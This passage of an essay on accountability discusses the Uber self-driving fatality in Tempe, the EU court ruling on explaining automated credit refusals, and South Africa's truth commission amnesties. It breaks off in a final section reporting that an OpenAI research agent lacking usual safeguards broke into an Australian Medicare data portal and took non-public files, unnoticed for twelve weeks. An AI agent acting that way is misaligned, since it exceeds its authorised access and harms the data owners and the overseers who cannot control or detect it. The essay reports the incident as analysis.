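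Many readers will take "probable cause" to mean whoever was mainly at fault. The website Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted its own analysis by naming Vasquez's failure as the probable cause, since it had emphasised how badly people supervise self-driving cars. A failure can be both typical and a cause, so this isn't strictly a contradiction. But it is hard to see why her failure should be the cause and Uber's decisions only contributing factors. If Uber had left Volvo's braking system on, the car would probably have missed Herzberg or hit her much more slowly, whatever Vasquez was looking at.

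### One defendant

The Maricopa County Attorney's office would normally have decided whether to prosecute, but it referred the case to Yavapai County because it had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. In a one-page letter, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case to Maricopa County, which no longer had a conflict of interest. She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. She gave no reasons for clearing Uber, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain the decision further.

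In 2020 Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. The county attorney, Allister Adel, called distracted driving "an issue of great importance in our community", according to KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

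Vasquez was at fault on Feinberg's analysis. She knew she was supposed to watch the road but didn't, and if she had, she would probably have braked in time. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her situation to respond instantly. But she would have had a few seconds to respond if she had been looking. By contrast, nothing on the Therac-25 operator's screen in Tyler indicated that the machine was about to injure someone.

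Vasquez's share of the blame is less certain. Complacency can explain why attention drifts on a familiar route, and she had completed this one 73 times. It is a weaker excuse for the television show, which was already streaming when the car reached a public road. If her lawyers were right that she was looking at Uber's messaging program, she was still neglecting the road, but Uber would have contributed more to the distraction. She pleaded guilty, so no trial settled which account was true.

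The moral case against Uber is at least as strong. Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, so it knew about the danger, but it tested software that was not designed to expect them. It switched off a working safety system without fully replacing it. In the year before the crash, it had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) reports that five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put a second operator back in every car. Some employees had heard that Uber removed the second operator to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor.

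Polk may still have been right about the law, since conduct can be blameworthy without being a crime. But without her reasons, nobody can tell whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only that the criminal law did not cover its conduct. The timing was also unfortunate, because she cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's safety practices, while Vasquez was charged nine months after the NTSB had named Vasquez's failure as the probable cause.

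### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who coined the term "moral crumple zone", argues that when an automated system fails, people blame the nearest operator, who had limited control over the system. She argues that this protects the system and the company behind it.

Vasquez fits this description only in part, because she could have braked at any time. But Uber relied on its operators to handle emergencies that its software could not, so almost any crash the software caused would also be one the operator had failed to prevent, and the operator would be likely to be blamed for it.

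On the night of the crash, a police officer asked Vasquez whether she was the driver. "I'm the operator," she answered. The prosecutors saw little difference. In a statement reported by Gizmodo, County Attorney Rachel Mitchell said Vasquez "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle", and one of her prosecutors told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. But Uber had merged two jobs into one. A second employee used to record unusual events on a laptop, and now the operator had to look away from the road to record them on a tablet. The extra task doesn't excuse Vasquez, because she wasn't using the tablet before the crash, but a second employee might have seen Herzberg or told Vasquez to look up. Her lawyer argued that with only one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

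A person can deserve some blame and still be blamed for what others did. As with the Therac-25, Vasquez's guilt does not show that anyone else was innocent. Several parties were at fault in Tempe, so the case differs from the kind some philosophers worry about, in which a machine causes harm and nobody is to blame.

### Compensating and answering

Eleven days after the crash, a lawyer for Herzberg's husband and daughter said the matter had been resolved. She did not disclose the terms, and Uber declined to comment. Courthouse News' *Lawyer for Victim's Family Says Matter With Uber 'Resolved'* reported no sign that the family had filed a lawsuit. *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) pointed out that Uber had avoided a possible precedent on who is liable when a self-driving car causes an accident.

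Uber may have explained itself to the family in private, but like the insurer in the bridge example, it could have paid them without explaining anything. It explained a great deal to the NTSB, which had no power to award the family money.

A lawsuit might have achieved both, since the family's lawyers could have questioned Uber's managers under oath about the second operator and the brakes. The family settled instead, which is hard to criticise, because a trial might have taken years and they might have lost. Arizona law required Herzberg to give way to cars where she crossed, and Uber's lawyers would probably have brought up the drugs in her blood.

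Insurance Journal (2019) reported that her husband and daughter also filed a $10 million claim against the city of Tempe. They argued that the city had created a danger by laying a brick path across the median where people were not supposed to cross. The city has since replaced the path, but it would not comment on the claim. A city can remove a hazard, or pay for the harm it did, without explaining why the hazard was there.

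If strict liability had applied to Uber's tests, the family would only have had to prove that the test car killed Herzberg. They would not have needed to understand the software or work out which engineer or manager had made a mistake, and Uber could not have escaped liability by blaming Vasquez. Strict liability also seems fair, because Uber was testing an unfinished machine for its own benefit and Herzberg had never agreed to take part.

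But a strict liability case could end without anyone mentioning the second operator. The family could win without proving fault, so the court would have little reason to ask about it. Uber would want to know what had gone wrong, to avoid paying again, but it would have no duty to tell anybody. It might owe the same amount whether it had taken every precaution or switched off a braking system that would probably have saved Herzberg's life, so her family could not learn from the payment which had happened. This is a good reason to follow Nissenbaum in recommending strict liability while keeping it separate from accountability.

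### Whether the three add up to accountability

The NTSB's investigation came closest to the relational conception. Uber had to explain its conduct to a body that asked detailed questions and published its judgement. The consequences were mild, mostly bad publicity and recommendations that the NTSB could not enforce. Uber made many changes, but Arizona did not change its rules. Its governor, Doug Ducey, who had invited Uber to the state, suspended the company's tests eight days after the crash, which he called "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. Other companies could go on testing in Arizona as Uber had.

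The prosecution came closest to the moral conception because it concerned one person's fault and ended with her admitting guilt. The settlement dealt with liability, so it fits neither conception.

The three processes established how Herzberg died, made one person answer for her part in it and gave the family a settlement. But the people who decided to remove the second operator and switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking never had to publicly defend those decisions as their own. The NTSB was not trying to assign blame, Polk cleared the company without explanation, and the settlement made a lawsuit against Uber unnecessary. The people running each process could reasonably think that blaming Uber's managers was someone else's job.

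Herzberg's family had no formal role in the NTSB's investigation either. Every party to it had its own conduct to explain, and none was there on her behalf. If Uber was to blame for her death, then by Cooper and colleagues' second claim her husband and daughter belonged in the forum, with the power to demand explanations. The closest they had to that power was the right to sue Uber, which they gave up when they settled.

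## The right to an explanation of an automated credit refusal

In the European Union, a person who is refused even a cheap phone contract by an automated system can demand an explanation without having to show that anyone did anything wrong.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK because an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK wanted to know why. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, people subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

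D&B's answer to her was baffling. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and showed her a score that indicated very good credit.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to tell CK more. D&B went to court, arguing that its methods were a trade secret. It lost in October 2019 and the decision became final, but the company still told her nothing new. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused, saying that D&B had already done enough.

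CK then took the city to court. The judges in Vienna thought they would have to specify exactly what D&B must disclose, so they appointed an expert. He wanted D&B to hand over the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about CK, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. He also wanted a list of the scores D&B had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

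The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much. It worried that a company could give false information if the customer had no way to check it, which would make her right "meaningless and useless".

### What counts as an explanation

Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, and *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* mentions the dispute. The GDPR article CK relied on only entitles people to information. But the GDPR also lets people contest certain automated decisions, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice reasoned that nobody can properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation".

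The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly and briefly enough for the customer to understand which of her personal data it used. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse it from doing so. It also can't just send her the formula or a detailed account of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose D&B told CK that she would have passed if she had been five years older, or had lived in another part of Vienna. Although she could not change her age, she would know what to object to.

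The Court also held that if D&B had given the phone operator a different assessment from the one it showed CK, she was entitled to see the real one. D&B would also have to explain how it had arrived at the real result and why the two differed. The Court left the national court to decide whether D&B had complied (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

A company such as D&B that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or somebody else's personal data, must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that a country may not decide the result in advance, because the regulator or court has to weigh the interests in each case. Under this procedure, a customer doesn't have to take the company's word about the information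 it withholds, whereas hospitals had to take AECL's word about the Therac-25's software.

### Asking without alleging a wrong

To be entitled to an explanation, CK needed only to be the subject of a decision that a computer had made without human involvement and that affected her legally or in a similarly significant way. She did not have to show that D&B had made a mistake or broken the law, so D&B owed her an explanation even if the score was accurate and she really was a bad risk. It would have owed her one even if another operator had given her a better contract the next day, so she did not have to prove harm in the ordinary sense. A customer whom the computer accepted could presumably ask too, since signing a contract has legal effects.

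This condition is weaker than the one in Duff's example of the damaged car, where the driver has at least done something that looks like a wrong. Here, nobody needs to suspect D&B of wrongdoing. CK belongs in the forum because D&B's decision affected her, and Cooper and colleagues' claim about victims allows for that.

As with the car, there is a practical reason not to require proof of fault. Only D&B knew how it had calculated the score, so CK could not have shown that the calculation was faulty without the explanation she was seeking.

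But this right applies only if an automated decision has been made. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), repeated that the possibility of being affected is not enough. The lower court had not established that an automated decision had been made about the man who wanted the explanation, or how it had affected him. Someone who is only worried about what a credit agency might do with his data therefore can't use this right to find out how it scores people.

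### When information becomes accountability

If D&B published a description of its methods on its website, it would be transparent but not yet accountable, like the county that published its bridge inspection reports. CK's right goes further because it requires D&B to explain to a particular person what it did to her. This supplies several of Bovens's seven elements, but only part of the third, since D&B must explain how it scored her but need not justify scoring people that way.

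The GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects, but it makes exceptions, such as when a contract requires the decision or the person has explicitly consented to it. In those two cases, the applicant may give her view, contest the decision and ask for a person to review it, though the reviewer will usually work for the company that made it.

CK can also form a judgement of D&B's answer, but D&B can ignore it. She can't take her business elsewhere, because D&B's customer was the phone operator. If her only right were to receive an explanation, D&B's answer would be what Bovens calls "non-committal provision of information". He thinks the possibility of consequences turns providing information into being held to account. Cooper and colleagues report that those who apply his definition to algorithms similarly think algorithms need to be explainable, but that this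 is not enough to make anyone accountable for them.

Regulators and courts can do much that CK cannot. A regulator can demand all the information it needs for its work, including information that CK may never see, so it can check whether an explanation is true. It can also find that a company broke the law. In one such decision, published by the privacy group noyb (2025), the regulator found that a company had violated a man's rights by automatically calculating a risk score for him and passing it on. The company had also failed to tell him about the automated decision-making or give him proper access to information about it.

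Regulators can fine lenders that don't adequately explain automated refusals. Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in 2023, according to Enforcement Tracker, an online database of fines. The bank had automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit history and a high income, who then asked why. In 2025, Hamburg's regulator fined a finance company €492,000, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company had automatically refused several customers with good credit and had not adequately answered their requests for reasons. People can also sue for compensation for a breach of the GDPR.

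One customer's complaint can affect other companies. Two weeks after the ruling in CK's case, the Austrian regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services about the Court's decision on credit scoring.

The whole arrangement therefore amounts to accountability in Bovens's sense, although CK herself holds only some of the powers. It can fail her wherever she depends on somebody else. She had a regulator's order and a final court decision in her favour by 2019, but more than five years later judges were still working out what D&B had to tell her.

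### Why people might need explanations

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations, regardless of the law. She begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. Because he doesn't know the rules, he can't contest the verdict and couldn't have avoided it by obeying them. She compares him with schoolteachers in Washington, D.C., which began using a complex statistical model in 2009 to help decide which teachers to fire. Those who were fired could find nobody to explain why.

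Vredenburgh says that Josef K. and the teachers are deprived of "informed self-advocacy", the ability to look after one's own interests when dealing with an institution. It involves having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct to satisfy them, and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected. She thinks this matters most in institutions that have power over people and that they can't reasonably avoid, such as the courts, the welfare system and much of the labour market.

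She thinks an interest gives rise to a right if it is weighty, widespread and under threat, if the right would protect it better than the alternatives, and if people could not reasonably refuse to bear the burden. The right also has to be a right to *get* an explanation, because institutions that were merely free to offer one could keep quiet whenever it suited them.

Vredenburgh accepts that the right does not apply when little is at stake, and a single phone contract hardly seems important enough. But D&B's business is credit assessment, and a bad rating could also lead a lender to refuse CK a loan. She can't easily choose which company assesses her, even though she can shop around for a phone.

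Vredenburgh distinguishes two kinds of explanation that people need. They need causal explanations of what sort of conduct tends to bring about the result they want, so that they can plan. They also need normative explanations of what the rule is and why it is supposed to be a good one, so that they can object to it. If an employer rejects a job applicant because of her credit score, she probably won't know that employers use the score as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that it is a doubtful one, so knowing the rule alone gives her little basis for objecting.

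By this standard, the Court of Justice required too little. D&B could satisfy the judgment by telling CK that her address had counted against her, without giving any reason to think that people at her address don't pay their phone bills. She would need that reason to dispute the rule.

### Useless, burdensome or misleading

An explanation may be of little use to someone who doesn't know how to use it. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, a young man with bipolar disorder who applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test the employers used. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh uses the case to show that incomplete evidence is not enough, because most people in Behm's position would not have known what the score meant. But many of them would also have needed help to use a full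 explanation.

She accepts this, and argues that institutions should also provide free experts and advocates, as welfare offices do when they assign caseworkers. When Indiana tried an automated welfare system, people received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which form they had missed. She also accepts that an explanation won't reverse a refusal unless there is a way to appeal, though an appeals process is not much use to people who can't tell whether they have grounds to use it.

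The philosopher Seth Lazar's argument for explanations depends less on what each person does with hers. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises it as the view that those who exercise governing power must do so in a way that can be widely known and, if necessary, challenged. CK might gain nothing from learning how D&B scored her, but a journalist or campaigner who learned of the method could challenge it on everyone's behalf.

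Explanations also cost money, especially if a company has to tailor them to each person. Vredenburgh replies that a description of the general rules is often enough. For example, the Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with an algorithm that assumed people earned their income evenly through the year. Many claimants had seasonal work, so the government mistakenly demanded money from them. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing the details of how the government had handled their own cases. Vredenburgh also points out that American lenders already have to give the main reasons for refusing credit. However, Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* expects the procedure for trade secrets to add to regulators' burden, and says it is unclear when and how companies should consult them.

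Misleading explanations are harder to deal with. If a company sums up a very complicated model in a few simple rules, it may leave out what mattered, and the customer may wrongly think she understands the decision. A dishonest company could choose a summary that hides something unfair. CK could easily understand that D&B had given her data equal weight, but that didn't explain the refusal.

Vredenburgh would allow rough explanations where an institution hands out benefits, but not where it imposes serious harms or withholds something people are entitled to. In those cases she would prohibit methods so opaque that people can't learn how to satisfy the rules. She treats credit as closer to an entitlement, which suggests that some lenders would have to give up their most accurate models. They might then turn away a few people who would have repaid, and those people could reasonably complain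 too. Free expert help would not fully solve the problem, because an expert who sees only the company's summary can't tell whether it is true. A regulator who can inspect the model is better able to check.

*No right to an explanation* rejects the right more generally, arguing that people lack it in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Someone who takes this view could still want regulators to audit credit agencies for unfair patterns, which might protect more people than letters to individual customers would. But an audit of thousands of scores could easily find the system fair overall and miss a mistake in CK's.

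### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a related right. If an organisation used certain "high-risk" AI systems to make a decision about a person, she can ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She does not have to show that anyone was at fault. Unlike the right CK used, this one also covers decisions that a human made on the basis of the system's output. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

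Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the law on high-risk systems. It left Article 86 unchanged, but the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that a customer it refuses today has no right under Article 86 yet, because the bank's software is not yet legally high-risk.

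The Act will not apply to high-risk systems already in use before the rules take effect unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. If a private bank keeps its old scoring software largely as it is, its customers may never be able to use Article 86. They would still have the right that CK used, but only if no human played a real part in the decision.

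## Amnesty in exchange for answers in South Africa

CK could ask a credit agency for an explanation without accusing it of anything, but in South Africa in the 1990s, the people who owed explanations had killed and tortured. The new state offered to let them go free if they told the whole truth about what they had done.

Under apartheid, a white minority ruled South Africa and segregated its people by race. The constitution negotiated to end apartheid promised amnesty for political crimes, and in 1995 Parliament set up the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, chaired by Archbishop Desmond Tutu. The commission heard from about 21,000 victims, 2,000 of them in public, according to *Truth Commission*, a summary by the United States Institute of Peace. A separate Amnesty Committee, made up only of lawyers, dealt with the perpetrators.

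### The terms of the bargain

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission (2003) sets out the conditions in the sixth volume of its report. Only individuals could apply, on a sworn form, by 30 September 1997. They had to satisfy the Committee on these points:

- They had committed a crime or a civil wrong between March 1960 and May 1994.
- They had done it for a political objective. The Committee considered their motive, their orders, their target and whether the act was in proportion to its aim. Personal gain or spite ruled an applicant out.
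- They had disclosed all the relevant facts, including other people's roles and any attempt to hide the evidence.

Amnesty did not require remorse. An applicant who received it could no longer be prosecuted or sued for the act, and neither could his employer, even if that was the state. If he was in prison for the act, he was released.

The Committee took "relevant facts" to mean facts about the incident described in the application. Critics objected that a policeman could confess to the murder that investigators were about to uncover and keep quiet about the others. The Committee thought the law left it no choice, but called the criticism "serious and substantial".

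The Amnesty Committee counted 7,115 applications and decided 5,489 of them without a hearing. The South African Department of Justice's *Amnesty Hearings & Decisions* lists 849 grants and 5,392 refusals in a table dated 1 November 2000. USIP gives the same figures as though they were final, but 302 decisions were still outstanding on that date, and the Committee kept working until May 2001.

About 65 per cent of applications came from people in custody, and many prisoners seem to have presented ordinary robberies as political crimes. The refusals therefore don't show that the Committee was hard on political killers. Members of one police unit, the Northern Transvaal Security Branch, were refused far less often. According to the Apartheid Museum's *Unfinished business*, 30 of them applied for amnesty for crimes that included 45 murders, and the Committee granted it in 120 instances and refused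 it in nine.

If the crime was a killing, an abduction or torture, the Committee could grant amnesty only after a public hearing. It had to give the victims or their relatives at least 14 days' notice, and it found them a lawyer if they had none. They could testify, call witnesses and, with the Committee's permission, cross-examine the applicant. Those who knew nothing about the facts could instead make a statement about how the crime had affected them. But victims could not veto or appeal an amnesty. They could only ask the High Court to review the decision, and the court would consider whether it was justifiable, not whether it was correct.

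Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch's *Truth and Justice* (2003) opposes amnesty for such crimes in principle, but gives the process credit for open hearings where survivors could oppose an application.

### The bombs sent to Ruth First and the Schoons

In August 1982 a parcel bomb killed Ruth First, an opponent of apartheid who was lecturing at a university in Mozambique. In June 1984 another killed Jeannette Schoon, who was lecturing in Angola, and her six-year-old daughter Katryn. Craig Williamson and Roger Raven, members of the Security Branch, applied for amnesty for the killings.

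Everyone at the hearing accepted that the bombs had killed the three victims. They disagreed about why the two men had sent the bombs and whether the men were telling everything they knew. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's report records the Committee's findings and the objections the families later took to the High Court.

One issue was whether Williamson had known that a child might open the parcel. He testified that he had not expected the Schoons to have their children with them in a military zone, and had thought the children were in London. The families said the Committee had not properly considered what the men knew about the Schoons' domestic arrangements. The Committee found that Katryn had died "in the crossfire", although she was killed by a parcel bomb and not in an exchange of fire.

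One issue was whether the women were political targets. The Committee found that, despite their university jobs, First and the Schoons were still involved in the struggle waged by the African National Congress (ANC) and its communist allies. The families denied that the Schoons were still doing political work, and said the police had already achieved their aim by driving them out of South Africa.

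The families also saw malice in a remark that it served the Schoons right because they had used their daughter as "their bomb disposal expert". The Committee found no evidence that Williamson had acted out of malice, but it did find some evidence that his superiors had given him orders.

It also found the killings proportionate because they had succeeded in shocking and demoralising the ANC. This is the weakest part of the decision, since by that reasoning a more shocking murder would more easily count as proportionate.

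Finally, the Committee was satisfied that both men had made full disclosure. The families disagreed, saying the men had not fully explained whom they meant to kill, how they had built and packed the bombs, which of them had done what, and how far a police general, Petrus Coetzee, was involved.

The Committee granted both men amnesty on 30 May 2000. It did not oppose the families' challenge to the decision, but Williamson and Raven did, arguing that the law did not allow anyone to challenge a grant of amnesty. The case was still pending when the Commission published its report in March 2003.

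In December 1989 members of the security forces blew up a car near Port Elizabeth, killing three black colleagues and an informer. Nine policemen applied for amnesty, but the Committee believed only one, Eugene de Kock, and refused the other eight. It concluded that the killers wanted to stop the victims from exposing illegal police activities, which was not a political objective. It also found that most of the applicants had not told the whole truth. Four of the applicants persuaded the High Court to order a new hearing.

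### What the dispute over sanctions is about

Writers disagree about whether someone can be held to account if nothing can happen to them afterwards. Bovens agrees with the political scientist Richard Mulgan that possible sanctions are part of accountability. The political theorist Mark Philp thinks it is enough that somebody can require the actor to explain and justify what he did, and he treats what happens next as a separate matter.

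Williamson's case seems at first to support Philp. He explained three killings to a body that could question him and judge his answers, and was then granted amnesty. If accountability required punishment, he would not have been held to account, which is hard to believe after a long public hearing.

But Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and they were possible while Williamson was testifying. If the Committee had refused him amnesty, prosecutors could have charged him and the families could have sued. Bovens also prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because a forum may reward an actor as well as punish him, and amnesty was a very large reward for a prisoner. He even counts having to give an account in front of television cameras as a consequence. The Committee had let the cameras in reluctantly, fearing they would discourage people from applying.

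So both definitions fit the case, though Bovens's fits almost too easily. If answering in public is itself a consequence, nearly anyone who has to do so meets both definitions. They would give different results only when someone answers in private to people who can do nothing with the answers. The law allowed closed hearings, though the Committee never held one. If Williamson had been certain of amnesty but the law had still required him to sit in a closed room with First's daughters and answer their questions, Philp could call that accountability. Bovens could do so only if the daughters' opinion of him counted as a consequence.

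It would surely have been worth something to them. But why would he have told them the truth? A duty to answer usually needs some penalty for silence or lying, and that is different from a penalty for the killing. The amnesty law relied mainly on the first kind. A murderer who told all could go free, while one who lied risked prison for the murder. (The two were not entirely separate, because the Committee could also refuse a truthful man whose crime was out of proportion to its aim.)

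The dispute is about whether the forum must also be able to act on what it learns about the conduct itself. Philp seems right that it need not, since First's daughters could be owed an answer, and receive one, even if nobody could punish the man who gave it. But Bovens is right that an arrangement without any threat behind it is likely to get few answers. The museum says that the first five policemen to apply rushed to escape prosecution. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission counted only 31 applicants from the defence force. Only five of them applied for violations abroad, although the commission had received reports of a great many in neighbouring countries. Soldiers may have had several reasons for not applying, but one plausible reason is that they did not expect anyone to prosecute them.

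### Answering without being liable

Duff's distinction between being answerable and being liable describes the bargain more exactly. In an ordinary trial the defendant is answerable first, and becomes liable to conviction and punishment only if he has no good answer. He can avoid liability by showing, for example, that he didn't do it or that he was defending himself.

Applicants could not get amnesty by claiming self-defence or innocence, because the Committee could release people from liability only for wrongs they had committed. In some groups of prisoners convicted together of a political crime, those who admitted it went free, while others who denied it and seemed to have been wrongly convicted stayed in prison. The Committee called this a "patent injustice" but could only recommend that the president look at their cases.

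Duff holds that those who call someone to answer must be ready to listen. The Committee listened conscientiously. Applicants spoke first, in the official language of their choice and usually with a lawyer. Much of the burden of listening fell on the families, who could not get the facts without also hearing a killer explain why he had thought his victim was a fair target. They did not have to accept his reasons, and the Schoon and First families didn't.

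*Moral and Criminal Responsibility* also discusses what gives someone the right to call another person to account, and what can undermine that right. A private person may lose the standing to blame through hypocrisy or complicity, and a new state has a similar difficulty with the old state's agents. Murder was a crime under apartheid too, so a court could try Williamson in the name of the state whose law he broke. But that state had employed him and, according to the Committee's findings, its officers had given him his orders. If the new South Africa was the same state under a different government, it was calling its own agent to account for following its orders.

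It could reply that it now spoke for people whom the old state had shut out, including the victims. The Constitutional Court had said in 1996 that victims would receive the "collective recognition of a new nation" that they had been wronged. On this view, the Committee called Williamson to account in the name of a political community to which both he and the Schoons belonged. That claim is more convincing if the community also questions its own side. The Commission found the ANC, which had won the election, responsible for killing and injuring civilians. On the morning the Commission was due to hand over its report in 1998, the ANC went to court to stop it from publishing those findings, but the Commission still published them.

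### What belonged to the families

In 1996, people who had never agreed to the bargain asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the amnesty. They were the Azanian Peoples Organisation (AZAPO), a political movement, and three relatives of murdered activists, including the widow of Steve Biko, who had died after police beat him in detention. They said they had a right to see the killers prosecuted and to receive compensation from both the killers and the state. They also argued that the amnesty denied them the court hearing that the constitution promised everyone for their disputes.

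In *Azanian Peoples Organisation (AZAPO) and others v. President of the Republic* (1996), Judge Ismail Mahomed accepted most of the applicants' premises. He said amnesty "effectively obliterates" victims' right to take wrongdoers to court. But he held that the amnesty law was valid because the constitution had instructed Parliament to provide for amnesty.

He also defended the bargain. The old state had worked in secret, many witnesses were dead, and records were hard to get. He argued that without amnesty, the families would keep an "abstract right" to a prosecution that would probably fail, and would never learn what had happened. Amnesty would give the killers a reason to tell them. He added that the old rulers might never have agreed to a democratic constitution that left them open to revenge.

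This argument is weaker as a defence of exempting the state from liability. Mahomed admitted that a policeman who was protected from liability himself would often confess even if the government then had to pay. He instead defended the state's exemption by pointing to the shortage of money. Millions of people had suffered under apartheid without gaining a legal claim, and Parliament could decide to spend its limited funds on schools, housing and health care that would help them too.

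Judge John Didcott agreed with the result but was unhappy about this part. He thought that many people's lack of a right to compensation was a poor excuse for taking that right from the few who had it, and that nobody had estimated the cost. He accepted it, "rather reluctantly", because he thought years of lawsuits against the state would keep the conflict alive and because the constitution recognised a need for reparations. Even so, the families were exchanging enforceable claims for an "indeterminate prospect" of reparations.

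The Constitutional Court of South Africa decided whether the constitution allowed the bargain and expressly left aside whether the bargain was wise. Its judgment therefore does not settle whether a state may waive what a wrongdoer owes his victims.

The answer seems to depend on what is being waived. Prosecutors often drop cases against a victim's wishes, and few people think punishment belongs to the victim in the way a debt does. Compensation is more like a debt. A government may take someone's land to build a road, but it has to pay for it, and reparations were supposed to be the payment for the claims victims lost. Amnesty freed successful applicants from liability at once, while victims had to wait for Parliament to act on reparations. In 2003 Tutu wrote in his foreword to the commission's report that the country still owed them a great deal.

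The amnesty was, however, meant to obtain an explanation. A family that got a full account might well not have got one from a trial, since criminal defendants have strong reasons to lie, and applicants often admitted to the Committee that they had lied in such trials. A family that lost its right to sue and got a bad account has a much stronger complaint than one that got a full account.

The amnesty stopped First's daughters from suing Williamson for damages, but no law could release him from what he morally owed them. They could still demand an apology, and if Wallace is right that a wronged person has a complaint that is hers alone, only they could decide whether to forgive him.

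### The prosecutions that never followed

When the Committee refused amnesty, the case was supposed to return to the ordinary law. The threat of prosecution was weaker in practice, because prosecutors could not use anything the applicant had told the Committee or any evidence found through it. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also objected that in 2002 the government had pardoned 33 prisoners, including at least some whom the Committee had denied amnesty.

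Very few prosecutions followed, and relatives came to suspect that politicians had blocked them. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry under Sisi Khampepe, a retired judge who had sat on the Amnesty Committee. The inquiry can compel people to testify and hand over documents and, with a warrant, can search premises, according to Daily Maverick's *Khampepe Commission Connects Old Political Interference to Today's Criminal Justice Crisis* (2026). Two former presidents, Thabo Mbeki and Jacob Zuma, tried to have her removed. The Constitutional Court dismissed their application on 31 August 2026, as Thamm reported in *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe* (2026).

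Lukhanyo Calata's father was one of the Cradock Four, activists whom security police murdered in 1985. Calata told the inquiry that in 2017 John Jeffery, then deputy justice minister, had described the lack of prosecutions as part of a "negotiated settlement" between the ANC and the old government. Jeffery denied saying that the ANC made such compromises, according to allAfrica's *'No Political Decision' to Halt Apartheid Prosecutions* (2026).

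Other witnesses have said that the National Prosecuting Authority was responsible. Two former heads of the justice department said that the authority alone made the decisions about prosecutions (Kgwadi, 2026, *Former DGs say TRC prosecutions were solely the NPA's responsibility*). Mbeki told the inquiry much the same in October and denied any political interference (Sokutu, 2026, *'The NPA should take full responsibility for failing TRC victims and families'*). Brigitte Mabandla, a former justice minister, denied telling a senior prosecutor to halt the cases (Thamm, 2026, *Former justice minister Brigitte Mabandla denies instruction to halt post-TRC prosecutions*). Jeff Radebe, another former justice minister, said he knew of no deal and recalled no intervention over the delays (Thamm, 2026, *Saw nothing, heard nothing*).

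They may be telling the truth. But Duff points out that a person must be able to answer when we call on them, as well as when they acted, and after twenty years it is hard to tell whether someone has really forgotten. The delay has damaged the original cases in the same way.

Khampepe's report is due on 18 December 2026, according to *Khampepe Commission Tests South Africa's Rule of Law* (Diarra, 2026). The Constitutional Court had upheld the amnesty partly because it was limited to people who made a full disclosure. If politicians did stop the prosecutions, they gave killers who had never applied for amnesty much the same protection as Williamson, without requiring them to tell the families anything.

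## An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health data portal

In 2026 an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not learn of it for twelve weeks. An AI agent is a program that chooses its own steps in carrying out a task, and OpenAI says it never intended this one to break in anywhere. During those weeks the government had nothing to ask about, unlike Ruth First's family, who always knew that someone had killed her and roughly what to ask.

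### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had set the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and texts. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

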